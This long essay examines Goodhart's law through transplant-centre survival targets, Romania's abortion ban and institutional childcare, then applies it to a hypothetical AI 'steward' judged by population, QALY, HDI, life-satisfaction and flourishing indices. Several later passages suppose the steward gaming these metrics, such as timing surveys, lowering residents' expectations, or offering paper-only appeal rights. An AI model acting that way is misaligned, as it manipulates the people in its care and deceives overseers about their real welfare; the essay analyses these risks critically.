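A hospital can protect its survival rate by choosing whom to operate on. Natasha Dolgin found that liver centres had begun to remove more patients from their waiting lists as "too sick to transplant", a label with no common definition (reported in MedCity News, 2016). Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013) found in *Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume* that kidney centres with at least one poor rating later did an average of 22.4 fewer transplants, while other centres did 7.8 more. The poorly rated centres may have become more cautious, but patients or their doctors may also have avoided them.

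Ng's study is better evidence that the centres themselves became more cautious. It uses records of kidney offers from 2003 to 2012 to estimate each centre's death ratio at the time of each offer, and compares centres with similar ratios before and after the 2007 rule. Centres at the threshold became 22 percent less likely to accept a kidney. They mostly turned down medium- and high-risk matches, and small centres, where one death changes the ratio most, were the most cautious. A centre doesn't have to tell a patient when it refuses a kidney on their behalf.

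In a second paper, *Do transplant centers change strategies after a poor performance?* (2024), Ng found no sign that centres flagged by CMS then cut back on risky kidneys. The two results may be compatible, because the second paper compares centres just above the cutoff with centres just below it. If both groups were already refusing risky kidneys for fear of being flagged, the comparison would show no difference.

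These refusals matter because a transplant at a mediocre centre is much better than none. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Kidney Transplant Center Performance and the Survival Benefit of Transplantation*, followed 223,808 people on waiting lists. Compared with staying on the list, a transplant from a deceased donor was associated with a 76 percent lower risk of death at the best-rated centres and a 60 percent lower risk at the worst-rated. Healthier patients are more likely to get a transplant, which may exaggerate the benefit even after statistical adjustment, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

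The rule may not have increased the total number of deaths. Ng found little change in mortality among all patients who received a kidney offer, and concluded that the rule mainly redistributed transplants. A kidney that one centre refuses can still save another centre's patient, though some refused kidneys are discarded. The caution may not even have helped the centres, since those that accepted lower-quality kidneys were no more likely to get poor ratings.

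The target also did some good. Before 2007, the national transplant network had only twice recommended that the government remove a centre's certification. In the decade or so after the rule, more than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding because of deficiencies, and about 40 others agreed to make improvements under supervision. Deaths after kidney transplants fell between 2003 and 2012, although better medicine could explain much of the decline.

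#### Changing the target

In 2021 the transplant network approved four measures to replace its two one-year survival rates. *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Two Year Monitoring Report* (Schnellinger, Gauntt and Noreen-Burns, 2024) lists them as deaths before transplant, acceptance of organ offers, survival of the transplanted organ to 90 days, and its survival from 90 days to one year. A programme can now attract scrutiny for turning down too many organs. Schnellinger and colleagues found no system-wide harm after two years, and more patients joined the waiting lists for kidneys, livers and hearts than past trends had predicted. Comparison with past trends can't rule out causes other than the new measures.

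Separate measures are useful because survival after surgery reveals little about the rest of a transplant programme's work. In *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs*, survival after surgery was unrelated to deaths on the waiting list or to the use of lower-quality organs, and few programmes did well on all three measures.

In July 2025 CMS began a trial that pays some kidney centres mainly for doing more transplants. *Inside-Out Overview of the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model* warns that centres could respond by putting poor kidneys into patients who may not benefit. The trial also tracks organ survival, but it began without adjusting that measure for risk, so a centre that took difficult cases would look worse than it was. CMS's *Medicare Program Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) describes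 a proposal to add the adjustment.

### Romania's target for births

In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most Romanian women. Exceptions included women over 45, women who already had four children, and pregnancies that resulted from rape or endangered the mother's life. Modern contraceptives were almost impossible to get. Ceaușescu wanted a larger workforce and later spoke of raising the population from about 23 million to 30 million by 2000.

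Births almost doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the average number of children per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7. Then women found illegal ways to end pregnancies, and by 1983 the birth rate had fallen back to about its 1966 level. The government responded with stricter enforcement, including compulsory gynaecological examinations at workplaces.

Maternal deaths roughly doubled, from about 85 per 100,000 births in the mid-1960s to about 160 in 1989, the highest rate in Europe. Unsafe abortions caused nearly nine in ten of the deaths in 1989 and killed around 10,000 women over the whole period. After the new government legalised abortion in December 1989, the maternal death rate halved within a year. Survival was the right measure here, and it showed harm that could not be seen in the birth figures.

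By 1989 at least 100,000 children were living in state institutions. Most had living parents, although Western newspapers called the institutions orphanages. Both the decree and poverty contributed. In the 1980s Ceaușescu exported food and rationed heating to pay off foreign debt, so many families could not support the children they had, and officials encouraged parents to hand them over to the state.

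The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches compared children born shortly before and shortly after the abortion ban took effect, and found that those born afterwards had slightly more education on average. Educated women in cities had previously been the most likely to have abortions, so the ban increased the share of children born to them. Among children from similar families, those born after the ban did worse in school and at work, so a steward who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the ban was good for children.

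The state counted births accurately, but its target did not cover what happened to mothers and children afterwards. The decree also made births a worse indicator of family life. When couples could decide for themselves, a birth was reasonable evidence that they wanted a child and expected to be able to raise it. Births under compulsion no longer showed this, which makes the decree a causal case of Goodhart's law.

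### Children who survived in institutions

Survival figures could identify the worst Romanian institutions. At Cighid, a home for disabled children, well over a hundred children died in less than three years. Most children in ordinary orphanages survived. They had food, beds and some medical care, but one caregiver might look after a dozen of them and had little time to hold or talk to any.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied what this did to children. Starting in 2001, they randomly assigned 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions to two groups. They placed 68 with foster families, whom they recruited and paid, and left 68 in the state's care. They assigned the children at random because officials might have sent the healthiest ones to families, which would have made a comparison between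 foster care and institutions misleading. They also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the study did not take places away from anyone. The researchers also promised not to stop any child from leaving an institution if a family became available. Many children in the institutional group left over the following years, but the researchers still analyzed them in their original group. This preserves the benefit of randomization and probably makes the effect of foster care look smaller than it was.

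| Result | Assigned to stay in institutions | Assigned to foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental score at 42 months | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| IQ at 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Secure attachment to a caregiver at 42 months | 18% | 49% | 65% |

The general population averages about 100 on both tests. Foster care raised the children's scores by eight or nine points, more than half a standard deviation, but they still scored well below children who had grown up in families. At 54 months, 44 percent of the children assigned to stay in institutions had an anxiety or depressive disorder, compared with 22 percent of those assigned to foster care. Foster care made little difference to attention and conduct problems. The foster care group still had higher IQs at 18.

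Children who moved before 18 months of age averaged 94 on a developmental score at 42 months, while those who moved after 30 months averaged 80. This suggests that early placement matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomize the age at which children moved.

All of the children in the table had survived infancy, so the survival rate would have been the same for all three groups. It would have been accurate, and useful for finding places like Cighid, but it would not have measured how the other children were developing. Since 2004 Romanian law has barred the state from placing children under two in institutions unless they are severely disabled.

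## How far people under an AI steward resemble protected wildlife

The argument for expecting an AI steward to repeat conservation's failures has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The steward would be far more capable than the people in its care.
2. It could not fully grasp or measure what they value.
3. It would therefore judge its work by things it can count, such as how many people there are and how long they live.
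4. Those numbers could therefore rise while people's lives got worse, just as the count of right whales rose while their health declined.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is an inference from separate work on conservation and on AI, and people differ from whales in ways that weaken every step of it.

### How much more capable?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with what he calls the "second species" argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Carlsmith argues that such systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that the logic is loose. For example, people often compare AGI to aliens on their way to Earth, but humans get to build AGI.

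A powerful AI system becomes a steward only if someone puts it in charge of people or fails to stop it from taking charge.

A proxy can fail even when the steward is no cleverer than its wards. Ceaușescu's officials were no cleverer than the women whose pregnancies they policed, and the target for births still did terrible harm. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that greater ability would make such a failure more damaging. It would also make the steward's methods harder for anyone else to follow.

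Conservationists seldom have that kind of power. They are usually short of money and pursue several aims at once. With exceptions such as the salmon hatcheries, conservation failures are mostly errors in measuring animals or interpreting the numbers. Hospitals and Romania provide better evidence of what happens when people try hard to improve a number. So the wildlife record is a good guide to how an indicator can mislead a steward, but we can learn little from it about how much harm a very powerful steward could do by maximizing one.

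### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers how AI could serve people if its relation to them were like their relation to ants. Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want. Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by those humans. The humans succeed if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from looking after the ants well by human standards.

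In the first memoir, humans build bridges for an ant colony and spear anteaters, and they find the work deeply satisfying. Then ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have never studied disease, because their duties cover only tasks that ants can conceive of. As whole colonies collapse, they keep supporting the surviving ants and aren't especially troubled, since they are still doing their jobs well. An ant that judged the humans by the number of bridges they built and anteaters they killed would not detect a problem.

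The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and use it to farm anteaters. They release each one beside a colony because killing it there gives them the most satisfaction, and some anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans kill them. This resembles the story of people breeding cobras for the bounty, except that the British could understand what had gone wrong, while Conitzer's ants can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm.

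Each of the next four memoirs puts a different restriction on the humans:

- **They can study freely but must act as before.** They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it.
- **They can only give information.** They tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection to them.
- **They can take only actions that an ant would recognise.** They lead infected ants away from the colony, but may not develop an antifungal.
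- **They must never change the anthill.** They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants on Earth, although the ants might have liked to spread to other planets themselves.

In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would be a different kind of creature. The council could instead maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

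In most of the memoirs, the humans know what the ants ask for, but the ants can't ask for protection from something they can't conceive of. This supports a slightly different premise from the one in the argument. People choosing indicators for an AI steward could likewise cover only the dangers they already know about.

Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will be to people as people are to ants. AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then still contribute to its decisions with enough effort and help, though he finds this hard to believe. He thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly better than people at some things and worse at others. He also considers an AI that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be a person. This last case is closest to that of the zoo staff who have to infer an elephant's feelings from its swaying.

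### What an AI system could learn about people

Whales leave biologists no written record of what they value, but AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, letters, complaints and arguments about how to live. Carlsmith expects an AI far enough beyond human intelligence to know a person better than any parent or therapist does. If he is right, the premise that the steward can't grasp what people value is probably false, or true only in marginal cases.

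But a steward can understand a value without pursuing it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that cares about everything good except novelty. The supplement doesn't present this as likely, since engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably also stop the system before it went too far. It uses the example to argue that an agent with most human desires could still cause a catastrophe if it lacked one important desire and no longer needed anyone's agreement.

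Even if an AI steward understood human lives very well, the people overseeing it could not simply look inside it to confirm this. They would have to judge its work by results, which for millions of people means numbers. The steward might therefore end up working towards those numbers because its overseers needed them, even if it didn't need them itself.

### People can answer back

The most important difference between people under an AI steward and protected wildlife, such as right whales, is that people can say how they are doing, object to a decision, vote against whoever made it, or leave. A steward that can ask people how they are has much less need to infer their well-being from a population count.

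People's reports give the steward information that it may ignore, but their votes or departures can have an effect whether or not the steward cares. Romanians got rid of Decree 770 only after overthrowing the government that had issued it, which no animal could have done.

Reports lose much of their value if the steward can influence them. Suppose a city's AI steward is rewarded according to a monthly survey of residents' satisfaction. It could raise the score by repairing the housing, but also by sending out the survey just after a public holiday or by spending years persuading people to expect less. In the last case, a better questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because residents would honestly say they were content with housing they had once thought unacceptable, and the survey would record their answers accurately.

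People also need to know enough to object. If the doctors at Newark Beth Israel never told Darryl Young's family how poor his prognosis was, their failure to object to his treatment did not show that they agreed with it.

People have an advantage over protected wildlife only as long as their objections can change what the steward does. The ability to object can disappear gradually, without anyone abolishing it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could still hold elections then, but they would struggle to tell which decisions had hurt them. Leaving would not help if the same steward ran every place they could go.

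### Accurate care that nobody wants

A steward could measure well-being perfectly and still treat people badly. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that an agent out to maximize welfare could be nearly as intrusive as "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. His examples include Jim, who spends his evenings drunkenly watching trashy television but would get more pleasure from Mozart, and a slightly obsessive stamp collector. An agent that cared only about the total or average welfare in the world would want to correct them both.

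Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a sphere that is properly theirs. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on making paperclips. Most people would find this pointless, but a liberal would leave the paperclip makers alone unless they were hurting someone or breaking the law. Carlsmith wants a powerful agent to give other people's preferences some weight of their own and to help people on their own terms.

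He doesn't think an agent should satisfy every preference, since some people are sadists. He also doesn't think privacy excuses everything, since parents may not torture their children even in their own home. He admits that it is often hard to say what belongs to whom, and that his approach doesn't settle questions such as taxation.

Conservationists rarely have to consider an animal's own view of how it should live because, as far as anyone knows, an elephant has no considered opinion about that. People under an AI steward do. If freedom is part of flourishing, a welfare score that omits it is incomplete. If freedom matters for some other reason, the score could be a complete measure of flourishing, but the steward would still be wrong to act on it alone.

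### Should people be wards at all?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult to protect others, but not merely for that adult's own benefit. One practical reason he gave was that people usually know and care more about their own circumstances than any official does. A superintelligent steward might overcome this objection by knowing more. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, so a steward that made every decision in someone's life could harm them even if all of those decisions were right.

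Mill exempted children from his rule against interfering with people for their own good, and most people would also exempt unconscious patients and others who can't decide for themselves. The harder cases involve competent adults who choose badly when an AI would choose better.

In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, and that the same reasoning applies to curing diseases and preventing disasters. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as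 saying that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in control.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

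Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even the optimistic version leaves people comfortable but with no say over where their civilization is going, and that most of humanity has never consented to it.

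Commentators disagree about whether Amodei supports an AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer that he does from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a better plan than a handover, and that the only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

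Amodei's distinction is useful because the comparison with driving relies on a survival measure. Passengers choose where they are going and mainly want to arrive alive, so deaths per mile measure most of what matters about a driver, but no similar number exists for a government. Evidence that AI keeps people alive longer is a good reason to let it drive, but doesn't show how much freedom people should give up for a longer life. The distinction becomes less clear as AI takes on more tasks. A system that ran the hospitals, schools and job market would be making many of a government's decisions, even if it had taken on each role as a separate task.

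Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how they could ever establish that. They would presumably have to rely on indicators, and if those were wrong, they might find out only after they had lost the power to reverse their decision.

Mills reports that Elon Musk expects humans under superintelligence to become "like pet Labradors". This is a better comparison than wildlife in some ways, since owners know their dogs as individuals and usually love them. A Labrador can have a long, healthy and apparently happy life and score well on every indicator a vet might use, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies.

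### When the number of people is part of the goal

Governments usually want a larger population for the sake of something else, as Ceaușescu did when he wanted workers. But some moral theories make the number of people part of the goal itself, so under them a head count is more than a proxy. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

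According to the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare in total:

total welfare = number of people × average welfare

If everyone's life is good, doubling the population at the same average makes the outcome twice as good on the total view. Only average welfare matters on the average view, so the number of people is at most a sign of something else, such as whether they are healthy enough to have children.

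In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. However large and happy a population is, a much bigger one would be better even if its members had lives barely worth living. In this invented example, a welfare of 0 means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

| Population | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare | Average |
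|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion, plus 10 billion more | 100 for the first group, 40 for the second | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | 20 billion | 75 | 1,500 billion | 75 |
| Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion | 1 |

The total view ranks Z above A. Rejecting the total view doesn't entirely remove the problem, as the two middle rows show. A+ is A plus 10 billion extra people whose lives are worth living and whose existence harms nobody, so it hardly seems worse than A. B is better than A+ in total, on average and in equality. It seems to follow that B is no worse than A, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to Z.

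The average view avoids Z but has unpleasant consequences of its own. Suppose 90 people have a welfare of 80 and ten have a welfare of 30, for an average of 75. If the ten die painlessly, the average among the living rises to 80. The average health of right whales could also rise because the least healthy died. For the whales, that would be an error in measuring the goal, whereas the average view would count the rise in people's welfare as success in reaching it.

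Another approach is to subtract a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the level is 10, each person in A adds 90 and each person in Z subtracts 9, so A is far better. But adding someone with a welfare of 5 would then make the outcome worse, even though that person's life is worth living. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory that avoids all of these results.

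This disagreement would matter in practice if an AI steward had enough power. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian has no special attachment to human bodies and would in theory replace them with whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. A steward that maximized total welfare might therefore eliminate the people it was supposed to look after.

Others believe that a steward has duties to the people who exist but no duty to create more. They would still want to prevent extinction, because it would probably kill everyone alive. Supporters of the total view would want to prevent it because of all the good lives that would never happen. Both groups could therefore agree on a minimum population that gains elsewhere could not justify falling below, without agreeing that the steward should try to exceed it.

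## Indicators of human flourishing an AI system could be given

Governments and researchers already publish many figures on how people are doing, and an AI steward's overseers could make any of them its target. The figures that are easiest to collect are the weakest measures of flourishing. Better measures mostly rely on self-reports. People have already used a few of the shortcuts described here, but most are inferred from how each indicator works.

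### Population and deaths

A population figure comes from a census or from registers of births, deaths and moves. It counts people but includes nothing about how they live, so it can rise without anyone being better off. A city can raise its population by annexing a suburb, and a country can do so by restricting abortion and contraception, as Romania did.

Death rates are more informative because nearly everyone wants to go on living. The crude death rate is the number of deaths in a year for every 1,000 people, and it depends heavily on how old those people are. A town of 10,000 with 100 deaths a year has a rate of 10. If a new university brings in 5,000 students, one of whom dies that year, the rate falls to 6.7 although nobody is any safer. Statisticians avoid this distortion by comparing people of the same age.

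Infant mortality is the number of deaths before the age of one for every 1,000 live births, so it depends on what doctors record as a live birth. Cuban doctors work under infant mortality targets, and relabelling deaths is probably the easiest way to lower a death rate. Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell argued in 2018 that some doctors meet the targets by recording deaths soon after birth as deaths in the womb. Cuba reported about six late fetal deaths for every death in the first week of life, a much higher ratio than in comparable countries. The ratio is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any particular doctor relabelled deaths.

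### Life expectancy and quality-adjusted life years

To calculate life expectancy, statisticians work out how long a group of newborns would live on average if this year's death rates at each age applied throughout their lives. The result isn't a forecast. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, mainly because of COVID-19, and was back to 78.4 by 2023. The drop didn't mean that babies born in 2021 would lose more than two years of life, because pandemic death rates didn't last.

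Life expectancy doesn't measure quality of life, in people or in zoo animals. A steward could raise it slightly by prolonging the deaths of patients like Darryl Young. A steward responsible for only one region could raise it more cheaply by sending seriously ill people to another region before they die.

Health economists add quality to length with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY:

QALYs = years of life × quality weight

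The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead, and some states get negative weights. Patients usually describe their health in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers get the weights by asking members of the public to trade years of life for better health. If people consider ten years in some state to be as good as seven years in full health, its weight is 0.7.

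A steward that maximized QALYs would give less priority to saving disabled people. Suppose two people need the same operation and would each live another 20 years with it. One has a disability that lowers her quality weight to 0.6, so saving her gains 12 QALYs and saving the other patient gains 20. This is one reason American law since 2010 has barred Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The weights also come mostly from people who have never lived in the health state they are judging, and patients often rate it higher.

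Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) cover health but not poverty, friendship or freedom, except where these affect health. A clinic could raise its QALY total without treating anyone by encouraging patients to tick "slight" instead of "moderate" pain.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. Its creator, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, wanted a single number as simple as national income that would also reflect health and education. The HDI is the geometric mean of three parts. Here they are for an invented country:

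| Part | Data | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72 years | (72 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) | 0.80 |
| Education | Children can expect 13.5 years of school; adults have had 9 | Average of 13.5 ÷ 18 and 9 ÷ 15 | 0.675 |
| Income | $15,000 per person | ln(15,000 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) | 0.757 |

The country's HDI is (0.80 × 0.675 × 0.757)^(1/3), or 0.742. Because the income index uses a logarithm, an extra $1,000 raises it more in a poor country than in a rich one.

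Expected schooling is calculated from enrolment figures, so the cheapest way to raise the HDI is probably to enrol children in schools that teach them nothing. If expected schooling in the invented country rose from 13.5 to 16.2 years, the HDI would rise to 0.769. For the same increase, income per person would have to rise from $15,000 to about $26,000. Income figures can also mislead. Ireland's economy appeared to grow by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. Irish statisticians devised an adjusted measure to remove such effects.

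The economist Martin Ravallion objected in 2012 to the trade-offs that the HDI formula implies. In a country with a life expectancy of 50 and an income of $500 per person, less than $30 of extra annual income per person offsets the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, offsetting the same loss takes more than $5,500. Nobody chose these trade-offs, which result from multiplying the index's parts together. A steward that maximized the index in the poor country would accept any way of raising annual income by $30 per person that reduced life expectancy by less than a year.

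The HDI also leaves out safety, political freedom and how evenly a country shares its income. The UN publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. A typical survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Each person decides what matters and how much, so the answer can reflect things a statistician would not think to list.

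A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If a programme raises the satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years, it produces 100 WELLBYs. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values each one at about £13,000, so the government could justify spending up to £1.3 million on the programme.

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) object that a single summary score gives little warning when one part of life gets worse. Someone who loses most of her friends but gets a better job might still answer 7.

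The score can also change for reasons unrelated to people's lives. The economist Angus Deaton found that when Gallup's interviewers asked Americans about politics just before asking them to rate their lives, the average rating fell by more than half a point out of ten. A steward could therefore raise the score by changing the order of the questions.

### What does a seven mean?

People adapt to bad conditions in two ways that a survey can't easily tell apart. Someone who loses the use of her legs may find new work and pleasures, so that her life has improved since the accident and her rising score is accurate. Or her score may rise because she has stopped hoping for things she used to want.

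In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, surveyors in Singur, near Calcutta, asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the widows were no healthier but had learned to expect less.

Adaptation is far from complete, though. In studies that follow the same people for years, newlyweds usually return to roughly their earlier satisfaction, while many people who become unemployed or severely disabled do not. Satisfaction surveys can therefore detect some lasting harms, but they are least reliable where people have never known anything better.

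A second problem is that people may change how they use the scale. Suppose a woman rates her life 6 at age 20. By 30 her life is better, but she has met people whose lives are better still, so she again answers 6. This could be part of why average satisfaction in some countries has barely risen over decades of economic growth, though economists disagree about how much it explains.

The steps on the scale may not be equal either. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while half the people in another answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the step from 6 to 8 is three times as large as it looks, so that an 8 should count as 12, the second town's average is 7.5. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that rescaling answers like this can reverse many published comparisons.

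People from different cultures also use rating scales differently. Gary King and colleagues reported in 2004 that Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seventy years. Both groups also rated fictional people with more or less political influence. The Chinese respondents gave the same characters higher ratings than the Mexican respondents did, and correcting for this reversed the result. This method, called anchoring vignettes, works only if people apply the same standard to the characters as to themselves.

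Despite these problems, the answers are informative. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys of about 700,000 people in three countries and found that those who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their partners, jobs and homes. The relationship was close to a straight line, which suggests that people treat the steps as roughly equal. But nobody stood to gain from raising the scores in those surveys.

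### Asking about several parts of life

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, chose five domains that almost everyone wants for their own sake:

- happiness and life satisfaction
- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close relationships

A longer version adds financial and material stability as a means of sustaining the other domains. The survey has two questions for each domain, and people answer each from 0 to 10.

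The Global Flourishing Study uses these questions. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) reports that the study cost $43.4 million and is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In the first results, Indonesia had the highest average score, about 8.1, and Japan the lowest, about 5.9, yet people in Japan live more than ten years longer than people in Indonesia. A ranking of countries can't show whether this is because long life and wealth contribute less to flourishing than economists tend to assume, because Japanese people answer more modestly, or both.

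Comparisons within countries are less vulnerable to cultural differences. Hilliard and colleagues report that life satisfaction and happiness were highest among older, married, retired and better-educated people, and among those who attended religious services more than once a week. These averages across countries don't show what caused the differences. A steward that pushed people into marriage or worship could raise marriage or attendance rates without making anyone happier.

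A single average of the twelve answers would also hide losses. Suppose someone answers 7 to every question. Later, her two answers on relationships fall to 3 and her four answers on happiness and money rise to 9, so her average is still 7. A steward would have to look at each domain separately to notice the change.

VanderWeele's list leaves out freedom. Some psychologists include it, among them Carol Ryff, who counts autonomy as one of six parts of well-being. A person who was well cared for but had little say over their own life could score very well on VanderWeele's list.

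### Capabilities

Sen thought that a steward should ask what people have a real opportunity to do and be, which he called their capabilities, as well as what they do and feel. A food survey could record the same calories for someone fasting for religious reasons and someone starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

This approach deals with adaptation better than life satisfaction does, because a woman who has stopped wanting to go to school still lacks the opportunity. It also treats freedom as part of a good life, not only as a means to other things. But opportunities are hard to observe, since people use only a few of those they have. Researchers must also decide which ones count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public debate.

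One practical attempt is the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that asks adults how far they are able to feel settled and secure, have love and friendship, be independent, achieve things and enjoy themselves. Because the answers are self-reported, low expectations can affect them too.

The easiest way to raise a capability score is to create options that exist only on paper. An AI steward could give every resident the right to appeal against its decisions, make the form 90 pages long, and truthfully report that everyone can appeal. It could also offer a real choice while persuading everyone to choose the same thing.

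### A standard for choosing indicators

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, took a different approach. Its recommended practice IEEE 7010, from 2020, gives developers a procedure for assessing how an AI system affects well-being, and leaves the choice of indicators to them. They identify the people whom the system affects, choose a set of indicators, collect data, use the results to improve the system, and repeat the process. The indicators come from twelve areas:

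- life satisfaction, feelings and psychological well-being
- health, education and work
- community, culture and government
- the economy, the environment and human settlements

The procedure doesn't combine the indicators into one score, so there is no total to maximize. This avoids several of the problems with the HDI. But a developer can choose indicators that are already improving, or carry out every step and change nothing. Either would satisfy a customer who checked only whether the developer had done an assessment.

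### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and Teubner work at VanderWeele's programme at Harvard, and Bremen at the consulting company WTW. Ruan and colleagues propose a framework that would let companies and governments judge AI by its effect on flourishing. They divide flourishing into six dimensions and give examples of what to measure:

| Dimension | From surveys | From records |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Pain, sleep | Preventable deaths |
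| Emotional | Life satisfaction, anxiety | Waiting times for mental health care |
| Financial | Worry about normal expenses | Debt, savings |
| Relational | Loneliness, trust | Volunteering |
| Spiritual | Meaning, hope | Participation in religious or contemplative practices |
| Planetary | Connection to nature | Emissions, survival of species |

Ruan and colleagues include records because surveys are too slow and expensive for most companies. But a steward that uses records is relying on proxies again. They warn that a rise in sick leave could mean that workers are less healthy or that workers find it easier to take time off. They also list birth rates among the useful indicators of relationships, despite cases like Romania's.

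#### Adding people up

Total flourishing, F, is a weighted sum over everyone:

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ω_N F_N

F₁ is the first person's flourishing, ω₁ is the weight on that person, and N is the number of people. Ruan and colleagues use the weights to account for inequality. In an expanded version of the formula, they require the weights on the six dimensions to add up to 1. They set no such rule for the weights on people, so the total can grow just because there are more people.

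Suppose a city has 1,000 residents, each with a flourishing score of 8 out of 10, and everyone has a weight of 1. The steward brings in 1,000 more people. The city becomes overcrowded, the original residents' scores fall to 6, and the newcomers score 3.

| | Original residents | Newcomers | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 at 8 | none | 8,000 | 8 |
| After | 1,000 at 6 | 1,000 at 3 | 9,000 | 4.5 |

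The sum rises by an eighth even though every original resident is worse off and the newcomers are doing badly. Weights meant to help the worst-off make this problem worse. If scores below 5 count double, the sum after the change is 12,000.

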